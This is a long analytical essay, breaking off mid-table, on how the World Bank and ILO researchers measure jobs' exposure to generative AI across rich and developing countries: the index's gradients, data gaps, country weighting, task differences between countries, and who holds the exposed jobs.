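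Bank tellers are the standard historical example of demand growing after automation. Cash machines took over routine withdrawals, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks then opened more branches and hired more tellers, who spent more time advising customers. Tellers have a mean score of 0.58 today and so count towards automation exposure. Banks may not expand this way again now that customers can do most of their banking by phone, but the example shows that automating an occupation's main task does not have to reduce the number of people employed in it.

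Software that saves a call-centre agent an hour is worth less to an employer where wages are lower. A call centre in Manila may therefore keep a person on work that one in Munich would automate, even though both jobs have the same score. This would widen the gap between rich and poor countries beyond what the index implies, unless the software becomes so cheap that wages hardly affect the decision.

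Employers may also keep people for reasons unrelated to cost. Credit and loans officers are in gradient 4, but a bank may want a person to be accountable for refusing a mortgage. Ledingham and colleagues list legal duties, procurement rules and managers' choices among the factors, besides AI's capabilities, that affect what happens to a job.

The tool's design also matters, and Ide and Talamas (2026), whose research IESE Insight summarises, argue that autonomy is the decisive feature. An AI agent that can work alone for hours or days lets the most knowledgeable workers focus on hard problems, but it may replace the least knowledgeable. The same system could therefore assist a senior accountant and replace a junior one, even though their jobs share an occupation code.

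### Which tasks AI takes

The World Bank adopts an account by the economists Autor and Thompson (2025) that focuses on expertise. If AI takes over the tasks that require the most training, more people can do the remaining work. Employment in the occupation can grow, but pay may fall because the skill is no longer scarce. If AI takes over the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do may earn more.

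The index does not show whether AI opens an occupation to newcomers or makes its experts more valuable, and "automation" describes neither outcome well. If half of an occupation's tasks score 0.8 and half score 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, which puts the occupation in gradient 3 whichever tasks have the high scores. AI opens the occupation to newcomers if those are the expert tasks, and makes the experts more valuable if they are the routine ones.

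The World Bank applies this account to developing countries in figure 1.5 of its report, which draws on *Generative AI and the Global Redistribution of Expertise*, a background paper by Gmyrek, Segura, Winkler and Yu. The figure lists 16 occupations that are scarcer in developing countries than in rich ones and that might require less expertise once AI takes over some of their tasks. For example, a junior finance officer might be able to run a bank branch because AI could handle questions of risk and compliance. A policy analyst might be able to work as a town planner with the help of AI simulations.

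This hopeful picture fits awkwardly with the Bank's main figures. Seven of the 16 occupations, including software developers, hotel receptionists and proofreading clerks, are in gradient 3. The Bank therefore presents them in one chart as jobs that AI could open to more people and in another as jobs that AI is more likely to automate. Both could be true, since AI may make an occupation easier to enter while reducing the number of workers it needs. Six others, including pharmacists, university teachers and town planners, are in the "minimal exposure" class, so the main figures treat them as barely affected.

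The World Bank acknowledges that pay could fall sharply for workers already in these occupations. It expects the fall to be smaller in developing countries, where demand for such services is likely to respond more strongly to lower prices. It also says that causal evidence on these effects is still evolving. Figure 1.5 shows possible changes to entry requirements rather than changes employers have already made.

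### Assisted jobs that the figures leave out

The World Bank infers augmentation from partial automation, so it counts an occupation as "assisted" when AI could take over only some of its tasks. The raters behind the index were not asked whether AI would help a person do a task better. A job that AI improves without taking over any task therefore gets a low score and is left out of the augmentation figure.

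In the report's foreword, Indermit Gill writes that AI would enhance one in six jobs in developing economies and gives four examples: courts that clear their caseloads faster, teachers who prepare better lessons, nurses who interpret medical scans and farmers who learn when to plant. But the index classes judges, primary and secondary school teachers, nursing professionals and crop farmers as "not exposed", so none of them is counted in the one in six. Some of these uses rely on predictive AI, which the index excludes, but preparing lessons is an obvious use of generative AI. If Gill is right about these workers, the 16.2% estimate behind "one in six" is too low.

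The scores also cover only occupations' existing tasks, so they could understate augmentation. AI creates new tasks, such as labelling the data used to train it, and the World Bank regards this as the only one of AI's five main effects on work that is certain to raise employment.

However, new tasks don't always make a job better or safer from automation. Ledingham and colleagues asked a language model to redesign 10,000 civil service roles around AI. Administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while checking and assurance rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. The model mostly replaced exposed tasks with reviewing AI's output, and it gave much of the time saved to routine reporting and monitoring. The redesigned roles were almost as exposed to automation as the originals, though managers might redesign them differently.

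## How occupation scores become national figures, and why rich countries score higher

Once every occupation has a class, working out a country's automation exposure is a matter of counting workers. It is the sum of the employment shares of all the occupations in gradients 3 and 4:

A(c) = Σ w(o, c), over every occupation o in gradient 3 or 4

Here w(o, c) is the share of country c's workers in occupation o. If secretaries make up 2% of employment, they add 2 percentage points to the country's total. Crop farmers add nothing, whether they are 2% of the workforce or 60%. The same sum over gradients 1 and 2 gives augmentation exposure.

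The ILO–NASK scores do not vary by country, so the list of exposed occupations is the same everywhere. The gap between a rich country R and a poor country P is therefore:

A(R) − A(P) = Σ [w(o, R) − w(o, P)], over the same occupations

The whole gap in scores between rich and developing countries comes from their different mixes of occupations. The calculation does not account for wages, internet access, or differences in what a secretary does in each country.

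### A two-country example

This example uses invented numbers. Two countries each have 100 workers, and AI can do the same amount of an accountant's work in both.

| Occupations | Class | Country A (rich) | Country B (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, bank tellers and data entry clerks | Automation | 9 | 2 |
| Accountants and software developers | Automation | 5 | 1 |
| Shop assistants and taxi drivers | Augmentation | 17 | 15 |
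| Doctors, nurses and primary school teachers | Not exposed | 19 | 7 |
| Cooks and bricklayers | Not exposed | 47 | 25 |
| Crop farmers | Not exposed | 3 | 50 |

Automation exposure is 14% in country A and 3% in country B, while augmentation exposure is 17% and 15%. The World Bank's real figures show the same pattern because poor countries, like country B, have few accountants but many people working in shops and driving taxis.

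Suppose five of country B's farmers take jobs in a call centre. Its automation exposure rises from 3% to 8%, even though AI has not changed and the five workers probably earn more than before. A poor country's low figure therefore partly reflects a shortage of office jobs that people there would like to have, so it is not simply good news.

The claim that rich countries are "three times" as exposed to automation also depends on which occupations count, and the World Bank's list is made up mostly of office occupations. Suppose the World Bank moved shop assistants from augmentation to automation, and that their shares of employment in Poland (6.7%) and Guinea-Bissau (5.1%) were typical of rich and developing countries. Automation exposure would then be 20.9% in rich countries and 9.6% in developing ones. The gap would grow from 9.7 to 11.3 percentage points, but the ratio would fall from 3.2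 to 2.2.

### Farms, small firms and offices

Gmyrek and colleagues trace the link between automation exposure and national income to clerical workers and, to a lesser extent, professionals. Both groups have many jobs in gradients 3 and 4 and make up a larger share of the workforce in richer countries. In the United States and France, 30% or more of jobs fall in one of the four gradients, compared with 10% or less in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Automation exposure alone is below 3% in low-income countries.

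In the poorest countries, farming explains most of the difference. In Mozambique, 27% of workers are outside agriculture. If they were as likely to hold an automation-exposed job as the average worker in a rich country, Mozambique's automation exposure would be 0.27 × 14.2%, or 3.8%. Farming alone would then account for about 10 of the 14 percentage points separating Mozambique from rich countries.

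Farming explains less of the gap in developing countries as a whole. Farming would have to employ 68% of workers to bring 14.2% down to 4.5% by itself, far above its share in China, India or Brazil. So office jobs must also be scarcer among people who don't farm.

Larger firms are a likely reason that rich countries score higher. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, according to the World Bank, nearly 90% of people work in firms with fewer than ten workers, and more than half work for themselves. A market trader who keeps her own accounts is counted as a stallholder because paperwork is a small part of her job. A supermarket chain has enough paperwork to employ payroll clerks, bookkeepers and accountants. Both businesses involve the same tasks, but the index counts only jobs, and only the supermarket chain has separate jobs for those tasks.

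A comparison of graduates supports this explanation. Total exposure among college graduates ranges from 32.5% in low-income countries to 37.7% in high-income ones, a much smaller gap than among all workers (roughly 15% to 32%). Graduates seem to go into similar occupations everywhere, and poor countries have fewer of them.

### Survey data and its limits

To apply the formula exactly, a researcher needs to know how many people work in each four-digit occupation. This usually requires microdata, the individual records from a household or labour force survey. Gmyrek and colleagues used four collections of surveys: one for Latin America, one for West Africa, the second round of an international survey of adult skills (which mostly covers rich countries), and the World Bank's Global Labor Database for developing countries.

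They write that these gave them four-digit occupation codes for 50 countries, but their table of surveys lists 49 countries and shows four-digit codes for only 26. India's survey has three-digit codes, and those for the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy have one-digit codes. The replication files from Gmyrek and colleagues also include separate labour force surveys for Brazil, Colombia and Costa Rica, which may bring the total to 29.

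For most other countries, the data are tables of employment by two-digit occupation from ILOSTAT, the ILO's statistical database. The paper's conclusion refers to "detailed micro data from 135 countries", but most of those countries are covered only by these tables.

A two-digit code can cover occupations in several gradients. Code 25, for ICT professionals, includes software developers, web developers and systems analysts, each in a different gradient. An ILOSTAT table might show that 3% of a country's workers are ICT professionals but not how many of them are systems analysts, and the number who count as exposed to automation depends on that breakdown.

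In some survey records, the interviewer or statistical office entered only a broad code, such as 2200 for health professionals. The researchers gave these records the average score of all the four-digit occupations in the group, which counts rare occupations as much as common ones.

The surveys also come from different years. Albania's dates from 2013, Laos's from 2018 and Turkey's from 2019, while most of the others are from 2021 to 2023. The "existing jobs" in the World Bank's 2026 finding are therefore mostly jobs that people held before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. The mix of occupations usually changes slowly, so the age of the data should not matter much for farmers or teachers, but it could matter more for occupations that AI has already begun to affect.

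### Borrowing from a similar country

Gmyrek and colleagues filled in the missing detail by matching each country that lacked four-digit codes with a similar "donor" country that had them. They chose the donors with k-nearest neighbours, an algorithm that estimates an unknown value from the most similar known cases.

The algorithm treats each country as a point whose coordinates are its characteristics. The researchers used the share of workers in each one-digit occupational group, the percentage of people who use the internet, the World Bank region, GDP per person (adjusted for price differences) and total population. They took logarithms of GDP per person and population so that a doubling counts equally at any level.

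These characteristics have different units, so the next step is to standardise them. For each one, the algorithm subtracts the average across countries and divides by the standard deviation. It then measures the distance between two countries, a and b, usually with this formula:

d(a, b) = √ Σ [z(a, j) − z(b, j)]²

Here z(a, j) is country a's standardised value for characteristic j. A small distance means the countries are similar on most characteristics. k is the number of neighbours to use. The replication files describe taking only the closest match, so k is 1.

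The country then borrows the donor's detail within each broad occupational group. Its estimated automation exposure is:

A(c) ≈ Σ W(g, c) × a(g, donor), over every two-digit group g

W(g, c) is the share of country c's workers who are in group g, and a(g, donor) is the share of the donor's workers in that group who are in gradients 3 and 4.

In the country where ICT professionals are 3% of workers, they add 2.4 percentage points to national exposure if 80% of the donor's ICT professionals are in gradients 3 and 4. With a donor where the proportion is 50%, they add 1.5 points. The choice of donor makes no difference in groups where every occupation has the same class, such as a group containing only unexposed farmers.

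This is a sensible way to fill the gaps, because the broad occupation shares, which matter most, still come from the country itself, and most of the characteristics used to match countries are also occupation shares. Population makes less sense as a match, since there is little reason to expect two countries of the same size to have the same mix of clerks. A good test would be to hide Mexico's four-digit codes, estimate its exposure from a donor country and compare the result with the true figure.

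The bigger weakness is the small number of possible donors. Only eight high-income countries in the survey table have four-digit codes: Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia, Spain and Uruguay. The estimate for the United States therefore probably depends on how clerks and professionals divide into narrower occupations in a country such as France or Spain.

Some of the donors' surveys are also small. Belgium's has 2,670 records for more than 400 possible occupations, or about six per occupation. When Gmyrek and colleagues used seven of these surveys to study job tasks, they dropped occupations with fewer than five observations in a country, which removed more than half the data. Errors in individual occupations partly cancel out when added together, so the 14.2% average is more reliable than the figure for any one rich country.

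### Which countries are missing

Gmyrek and colleagues report a total of 135 countries, but their list contains 137, the same number as in the World Bank's chart. Coverage is very uneven across income groups.

| Income group | Countries in the background paper's list | Share of the group's employment covered | Countries in the World Bank's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 76% | 47 |
| Upper-middle | 34 | 31% | 38 |
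| Lower-middle | 41 | 99% | 35 |
| Low | 20 | 82% | 17 |
| All | 137 | 67% | 137 |

Coverage is so low in the upper-middle-income group mainly because China is missing. China has roughly 740 million workers, about a fifth of the world's total. Turkey, South Africa and Malaysia are also missing. Among rich countries, the data lack Japan, South Korea, Canada and Saudi Arabia, so the 14.2% does not include them.

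The chart's other source, Liu and Wang's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, is a study of how widely people in different countries use AI chatbots. It does not seem to have added any countries to the chart, since the background paper already lists 137.

The two sets of group sizes differ because the Bank's income lists changed. The paper's table uses an older list, on which Russia and Bulgaria were still upper-middle-income and Indonesia was lower-middle-income. According to the note under the chart, the chart uses the list for fiscal year 2025, but that list would put only 33 of the 137 countries in the upper-middle-income group, while the chart has 38.

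The extra five match a later reclassification. In July 2026, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam moved into the upper-middle-income group, and Togo moved from low to lower-middle income. The chart therefore appears to use the fiscal year 2027 list. This hardly affects the main finding, because all six countries count as developing on either list. Of the 137 countries, only Costa Rica moved from developing to high-income between the two lists.

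### Whether large countries count for more

An average for a group of countries can weight them equally or by the number of workers. In its note, the World Bank describes the chart as showing "the average score" across 137 countries and does not mention weights. Readers can use the published figures to test which method the Bank used.

Gmyrek and colleagues put automation exposure at roughly 8% across all the countries in their sample. If each country counts equally, the Bank's figures for its 47 high-income and 90 developing countries give almost the same result:

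(47 × 14.2% + 90 × 4.5%) / 137 = 7.8%

Weighting by employment gives a lower average. It would be between 6% and 7%, because high-income countries have only about a fifth of the workers in the sample. They would need about 36% of the workers for the average to reach 8%.

The automation figures fit equal weighting much better. The augmentation figures don't distinguish the two methods, because both give about 17%, which is what Gmyrek and colleagues report. Equal weighting is still an inference, and the Bank could have used different weights for the income groups than Gmyrek and colleagues used for the whole sample.

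If the countries do count equally, ten of them with fewer than two million people between them have a ninth of the weight in the 4.5% average for developing countries. That is ten times the weight of India, which has more than 1.4 billion people. The ten are Belize, Grenada, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Samoa, São Tomé and Príncipe, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu.

The 4.5%, or "one job in 22", is therefore an average across developing countries that counts Tuvalu as much as India. The exposed share of all jobs in the developing world could be different, because India has far more workers than Tuvalu. The World Bank's sentence about "4.5 percent of existing jobs" in low- and middle-income countries reads as though 4.5% were that share.

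Because countries are weighted equally, China's absence also has little effect on the published average. Adding China as a 91st developing country would raise the average from 4.5% to only about 4.7%, even if its automation exposure were 20%. However, China matters more than any other country when counting exposed workers.

### Why the percentages do not give a number of workers

The obvious way to find out how many jobs are exposed is to multiply each percentage by the number of workers. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, of whom roughly 650 million are in high-income countries and 2.85 billion in developing ones. (The World Bank's catalogue figure of 5.6 billion people in developing countries would imply a smaller workforce there, but it cannot be right, because it would leave more than 2.4 billion people in rich countries. The United States, the European Union, Japan, the United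 Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Australia have only about 1.1 billion between them.)

The multiplication gives about 92 million automation-exposed jobs in rich countries and 128 million in developing ones. But it is valid only if the percentages are averages over workers. An average that weights countries equally underrepresents India and leaves out China, and those two countries together have nearly half of the developing world's workers.

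Developing countries probably do have more exposed jobs in total. They would match the 92 million in rich countries if 3.2% of their workers were in gradients 3 and 4. In the upper-middle-income countries for which Gmyrek and colleagues have survey data, about 10% of female workers and 6% of male workers are in those gradients. If China's share is in that range, China alone has between 44 million and 74 million exposed jobs. The rest of the developing world would then need a share of at most 2.3% for the total to reach 92 million.

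That conclusion depends on China resembling other upper-middle-income countries. If only 2% of Chinese jobs were exposed, the rest of the developing world would need a share of about 3.7%, and the totals for rich and developing countries could be close.

Gmyrek and colleagues publish one headcount for augmentation, 441.8 million jobs in gradients 1 and 2 in the countries they studied. It appears in a part of the paper that covers 49 countries with 43% of the world's employment, or about 1.5 billion workers. That would put augmentation exposure at 29%, far above the 17% they report elsewhere. If the headcount refers to the larger sample of about 2.3 billion workers, the share is about 19%, which is much closer. Until the researchers clarify which countries it covers, the headcount is not a safe basis for estimating how many jobs are exposed to automation.

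Nayyar and colleagues list a better source, a restricted file that the background paper's researchers gave to the World Bank. It contains employment by four-digit occupation for high-income countries and for all others. Anyone with access to it could add up the workers in gradients 3 and 4 directly, at least for the countries it covers.

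## Whether the same occupation involves the same tasks everywhere

In comparing rich and developing countries, the World Bank assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. An accountant in Ghana who keeps a shop's books in a paper ledger therefore has the same exposure score, 0.51, as one in Germany who builds spreadsheets for a manufacturer.

Economists made a similar assumption before generative AI, when they used American task descriptions to judge, for example, which jobs people in other countries could do from home. According to *Global Divergence in the De-routinization of Jobs* (2022), this may be a problem because countries differ so much in technology, economic structure and skills.

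In the background paper, Gmyrek and colleagues tested the assumption that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere and concluded that it is false. They argue that standard exposure measures overstate the effect of generative AI in developing countries. The 4.5% and 14.2% figures include no correction for this.

### Two surveys of what people do at work

The test used two surveys that ask workers about their tasks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs one of them, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). PIAAC interviewers ask people aged 16 to 65 how often they do tasks such as reading manuals, negotiating and training others. Gmyrek and colleagues used PIAAC data for 31 countries.

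For poorer countries, the researchers used data from 15 countries in the World Bank's STEP Skills Measurement Program, which covers people aged 15 to 64 in low- and middle-income countries. This brought the total to 46 countries. STEP interviewed only people in urban areas, so the researchers removed skilled farm workers from both surveys, and any differences they found are therefore not due to farming.

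The answers are hard to compare directly because PIAAC records how often someone does a task, while most STEP questions allow only yes or no. Someone who reads one report a year and someone who reads reports all day can both answer yes to a question of that kind.

Many STEP respondents also did not answer the reading questions. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023) report in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* that non-response averaged 38% across STEP countries and was 56% in Sri Lanka and 63% in Ghana. In PIAAC it was below 1%.

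### Inferring tasks from computer use

Caunedo and colleagues worked around both problems by using the surveys' questions about computer use, which have the same wording and response options and which almost everyone answered. They used PIAAC to measure how computer use relates to other tasks, then used that relationship to estimate the tasks of STEP workers.

Gmyrek and colleagues applied it to individual workers. For each type of task, such as reading, they fitted a straight line to the PIAAC data:

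task score = α + β × computer use

α is the expected task score of a worker whose computer-use score is zero, and β is how much the task score rises with each extra unit of computer use. They then entered each STEP worker's computer use into the same equation to predict that worker's task score.

They combined the results into broader measures and expressed each one relative to American workers. A score of 0 is the American average, and −1 is one standard deviation below it.

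| Measure | What it is based on in PIAAC |
|---|---|
| Computer use | Using a computer at work |
| Non-routine analytical tasks | Reading anything from emails to professional journals, and spending at least 30 minutes finding a good solution |
| Non-routine interpersonal tasks | Sharing information, selling, persuading, negotiating, teaching, advising and planning other people's work |
| Routine manual tasks | Working physically for long periods |
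| Routine cognitive tasks | Having little say over one's own activities and time |

The equation doesn't include occupation, so a Ghanaian accountant who never uses a computer gets the same predicted reading score as a porter who never uses one, even if the accountant spends the day reading invoices.

Caunedo and colleagues checked whether such simplifications distort their results. Their findings hardly changed when they let the relationship differ between occupations, and then between richer and poorer countries. For most tasks, the predictions also correlated strongly with STEP workers' own answers. These checks are reassuring, but the last is weakest for reading tasks in Ghana and Sri Lanka, where most respondents had skipped the questions.

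### What workers in poorer countries do differently

Caunedo and colleagues found that people in richer countries do more analytical work, partly because more of them are in analytical occupations and partly because the same occupation involves more analytical work there. A country with 2.7 times the income per person scores 0.46 standard deviations higher on analytical work. Differences within occupations account for 0.27 standard deviations of that gap, and differences in the mix of occupations account for the other 0.19. The gap within occupations is widest for managers, professionals and technicians.

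Gmyrek and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped occupations by exposure gradient. Within each gradient, workers in high-income countries use computers more, do more analytical and interpersonal tasks, and do less routine manual work than workers elsewhere. Analytical work increases from gradient 1 to gradient 3 in high-income countries but stays fairly flat in middle-income ones. The comparison has no separate group for low-income countries, so the pattern is largely untested in the poorest economies.

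These studies compare groups of occupations rather than single occupations. Caunedo and colleagues used one-digit ISCO codes, which put teachers, engineers and accountants together as professionals. Gmyrek and colleagues used two-digit codes for most countries. The two-digit group that contains accountants also contains financial analysts, so the group's work could look less analytical in Ghana simply because a smaller share of its members there are analysts. Some of the apparent difference in tasks may therefore be a difference in occupational mix, which the World Bank's figures already try to capture.

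Only seven countries, all high-income, had four-digit occupation codes for this test: Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Workers' tasks varied with exposure in broadly similar ways across these countries, although Chileans did more interpersonal work at every level of exposure. This suggests that one set of exposure scores may work reasonably well among rich countries, but it provides little evidence about whether the scores suit developing countries such as Ghana.

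In the seven-country data, analytical tasks are most common around gradients 2 and 3 rather than in gradient 4, the most exposed, even though Gmyrek and colleagues call these tasks the primary targets of generative AI. Gradient 4 contains many clerks who follow set procedures, so a clerk who does little analytical work may be just as exposed as one who does more.

### How the adjustment works

Gmyrek and colleagues then estimated how exposed each country would be if exposure depended on tasks instead of job titles. They began with the ILO–NASK scores, averaged by two-digit occupation, and fitted this model to data from all 46 countries:

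exposure = f₁(computer use) + f₂(routine manual) + f₃(analytical) + f₄(interpersonal) + error

Each f in this generalised additive model is a smooth curve, so an increase in computer use can matter more at some levels than at others. The fitted curves show which kinds of work go with high scores. For example, occupations with more computer use tend to be more exposed.

The researchers used the fitted curves to predict a new score for each occupation in each country. If office clerks in one country use computers less than office clerks in another, their predicted scores can now differ. A country's adjusted exposure is the average of these predictions, weighted by employment:

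M(c) = Σ w(g, c) × Ê(g, c), over every two-digit occupation g

Here w(g, c) is the occupation's share of employment in country c, and Ê(g, c) is its predicted score there.

The adjusted averages follow national income much more closely than the original ones do. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise.

Part of this result follows from the method. In STEP countries, the researchers predicted the analytical, interpersonal and manual scores from computer use, so all four inputs to the model contain the same information. In Ghana, for example, an occupation's adjusted score depends only on how much its workers use computers. Since people in poorer countries use computers less at work, the adjustment was almost bound to lower their exposure.

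It still makes sense to consider computer use, because a chatbot cannot easily take over work that exists only on paper. But the model was trained on differences between occupations, such as clerks and bricklayers, because the original scores do not vary by country. No one rated the exposure of the tasks Ghanaian accountants actually do, so using the model to compare them with German accountants assumes that computer use affects exposure the same way between countries as it does between occupations.

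The adjustment is also better for comparing countries than for measuring overall exposure. A model of this kind normally reproduces the average of the scores used to fit it, so lower scores in some countries come with higher scores in others. It can indicate that the original scores are too high for Ghana relative to Japan, but not that they are too high worldwide.

The difference in survey dates probably makes the gap between rich and poor countries look larger than it is. The STEP data date from 2012 to 2016, while PIAAC data for some rich countries are from 2022 and 2023, and computer use increased in between. STEP's urban sample probably makes the gap look smaller, because office workers outside cities may use computers less than those in the sample.

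### A similar result with a different index

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, also found that task differences widen the gap. They used an older index that rates human abilities, such as deductive reasoning and hand steadiness, by how closely they relate to ten uses of AI. The index is not specific to generative AI, because those uses include image recognition and video games as well as translation and language modelling.

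The researchers kept 35 abilities and used American PIAAC data to find which survey answers went with each one. They then used the same formulas to score each worker in other countries from that worker's own answers. For STEP workers, they used answers about a range of tasks, whereas Gmyrek and colleagues predicted those tasks from computer use.

Their survey data cover 53 countries, including China, which is missing from the World Bank's estimate. They predicted scores for another 55 countries from indicators such as income, schooling and internet use. The 108 countries together account for about 89% of the world's employment.

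When each occupation had the same exposure score in every country, average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average. With scores based on workers' tasks, the difference grew to 0.8.

Lewandowski and colleagues attribute 78% of the variation between countries to tasks within occupations and 31% to the occupational mix. These shares overlap, so a term of −9% brings the total to 100%. The shares are less certain than the direction of the result. The paper's introduction gives 22% for the occupational mix instead of 31%, and an earlier version, *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), attributed about 47% of the variation to tasks.

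The study also gives a rough idea of how large the gap could be. High-income countries have 25.9% of employment in its data but 59.1% of the most exposed quarter of workers. This means about 57% of workers in high-income countries are in that quarter, compared with 14% elsewhere. The ratio of about 4.1 is higher than the World Bank's 3.2, even though the study leaves out farmers. However, the two ratios use different indices and cut-offs, so task differences may not explain why one is higher.

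The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but they are not independent, because both use PIAAC and STEP and depend heavily on digital work. In the formulas of Lewandowski and colleagues, how often someone uses email helps determine most of the 35 abilities.

The results for individual occupations are more useful for judging the 4.5%. Exposure varies most between countries for managers, professionals and technicians. Clerical workers have the highest exposure at every income level, and their scores vary little with national income, except that they are higher in the richest countries. The correction would therefore probably be smaller for clerks, who account for much of the exposure to automation, than for accountants and software developers.

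### When the task is the same but the country is not

Even if two accountants do identical tasks, one's work could be easier to automate because their firm has years of digital records while the other's has boxes of receipts. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) studied this in *Global Automation Atlas* by holding the tasks constant and varying the country.

Researchers used a language model to judge whether current technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of the work in each of 18,797 O\*NET tasks, in each of 124 economies. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the judgements changed from "exposed" under American conditions to "not exposed" under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

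The language model's country-specific scores may only reflect a general assumption that poor countries automate less. Garg and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict firms' reported use of AI in European data. Adding them improved the predictions for 19 of 23 countries, which suggests that the scores contain some real information. But most of those countries are rich, so the test is weaker evidence about countries like Ghana.

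The atlas covers every kind of automation, including machinery and simple rule-based software, and AI plays an important part in only about 35% of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries. Its 43.2% is therefore not a correction to the World Bank's estimate either, but it does suggest that accounting for local conditions, as well as task differences, would lower exposure most in poor countries.

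### Why there is no corrected 4.5%

Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted each country's average score, whereas the 4.5% is the share of jobs in occupations that score at least 0.5. A lower average does not show how many jobs would fall below 0.5. If every score in a country fell by 0.05, accountants would go from 0.51 to 0.46 and no longer count towards automation exposure, while bookkeeping clerks would go from 0.64 to 0.59 and still count.

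The researchers chose not to sort occupations into new gradients because that would require the spread of task scores within each occupation, and the adjustment produces only one predicted score for each two-digit group. They suggest that single-country studies could attempt a new classification with local data.

The 60% increase that Lewandowski and colleagues found in their gap, from 0.5 to 0.8, also can't simply be applied to the World Bank's. Increasing the World Bank's gap of 9.7 percentage points by 60% would give 15.5 points, more than the entire 14.2% in rich countries.

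The correction would probably still widen the gap. Many professional occupations are only just above the cut-off of 0.5, and their tasks differ most between rich and poor countries. If a fifth of the automation-exposed jobs in developing countries fell below the cut-off, the exposed share of jobs there would drop from 4.5% to 3.6%. The ratio between rich and developing countries would rise from 3.2 to 3.9 if the rich countries' share stayed the same.

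Clerical work is the main reason for doubt because the adjustment leaves out routine cognitive tasks, which generative AI may be well suited to automating. Caunedo and colleagues found that developing countries do more of this work overall, but their results conflict on whether the same occupation involves more of it there. Some clerks in poorer countries could be more exposed than their scores indicate if they do more routine paperwork than clerks in rich countries.

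The effect on augmentation exposure is harder to predict, and the 16.2% could rise or fall. An accountant whose score fell from 0.51 to 0.46 would probably move from the automation group to the augmentation group, but some jobs now in the augmentation group would no longer belong to either.

A proper correction would require task lists and ratings from the country concerned, for occupations defined as narrowly as accountants. The index's researchers had such data for Poland.

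## Who holds the exposed jobs and who can use AI

In low-income countries, fewer than 3% of jobs are exposed to automation. Automation is probably a small problem for most workers there, who farm or trade. But the exposed jobs are among the better ones available, and people with degrees are far more likely than others to hold them.

Gmyrek and colleagues broke exposure down by sex, age, education, industry and household income, using survey records from 49 countries, not including China.

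### Women, young people and graduates

In high-income countries, 17% of women and 11% of men are in automation-exposed jobs. The shares are 10% and 6% in upper-middle-income countries, and below 3% for both sexes in low-income ones. If women make up 45% of the workforce in rich countries, they hold about 56% of the automation-exposed jobs there.

Gmyrek and colleagues found that this gap remains between men and women of the same age and education who work in the same industry and in similarly urban or rural places. In their regression on 1.4 million workers, a woman's odds of having an automation-exposed job, rather than one with little or no exposure, were about 2.4 times a man's. For augmentation-exposed jobs, the ratio was only 1.2. The difference comes from the jobs women do within an industry. In a building firm, for example, the secretary is more likely to be a woman and the bricklayer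 a man.

Younger workers are also more exposed. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 are in automation-exposed jobs, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65. Much of this gap probably reflects schooling and choice of industry, because the oldest workers' odds were only 19% lower than the youngest workers' in the regression, which pools all the countries. American data suggest that employment has already fallen among young workers in the most exposed occupations.

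Exposure to AI varies most with education in poor countries. Graduates have similar total exposure at every income level, but in low-income countries 13.2% of them are in automation-exposed jobs, more than four times the rate for all workers there. That share is close to the 14.2% average for all workers in rich countries.

### Industry and household income

In high-income countries, total exposure is 41% in finance and business services, 41% in transport and communications, and 32% in commerce. In poorer countries, fewer industries account for most of the exposure. Commerce has the largest number of exposed jobs in low-income countries, mainly in gradients 1 and 2, which include shop assistants and market stallholders.

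Gmyrek and colleagues could also link jobs to household living standards in 16 countries, ten in Latin America and six in West Africa. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households are in exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. The difference is much smaller in Chile. Across the 16 countries, the exposed occupations with below-median incomes are mostly gradient 1 occupations, such as drivers, sales workers and handicraft workers. Occupations in gradients 3 and 4 tend to have incomes near or above the median.

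The researchers infer that augmentation would widen inequality, because better-off workers hold more of the jobs that AI might assist. They infer that automation might narrow it, but only by making some better-off workers poorer. They add that later changes in wages and prices could alter both effects.

The comparison uses income or spending per household member, so a well-paid clerk who supports many relatives can appear near the middle of the distribution. If that clerk loses the job, the whole household becomes poorer. Counting exposed workers therefore understates how many people depend on exposed jobs.

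### Adjusting for internet access

A worker usually needs an internet connection to use a chatbot. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore divided the exposed workers in each country into those with internet access and those without. By their count, surveys recorded access in 32 countries, although their table marks only 31. For the other 18 they predicted it with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

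log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that a worker has internet access. The x terms include the worker's sex, age, education, occupation and industry, along with the country's income per person, internet use, electricity access, urbanisation and mobile subscriptions. The researchers used Lasso, which shrinks the coefficients of predictors that add little, to stop the model from fitting chance patterns.

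They then multiplied exposure by p, the probability that a worker is online. If ten exposed shop assistants each have a 40% chance of being online, they count as four workers with access and six without.

To check the model, they classed everyone with a probability above 66% as online and compared the result with the survey answers. The model was right 83% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of respondents were online. If 80% were, guessing "online" for everybody would be right 80% of the time.

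The check also covers only countries with survey data, which are all rich, Latin American or West African. The 18 countries without data include India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Mexico. The estimate for an Indian shop assistant therefore depends on patterns in places like Peru and Senegal. A more demanding test would leave Senegal out, predict access there from the other countries and compare the prediction with the Senegalese survey.

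The adjustment makes a very large difference in West Africa.

| Jobs | Share of national employment | Share of these workers online | Exposed and online |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exposed jobs, Switzerland and Singapore | About 33% | All | About 33% |
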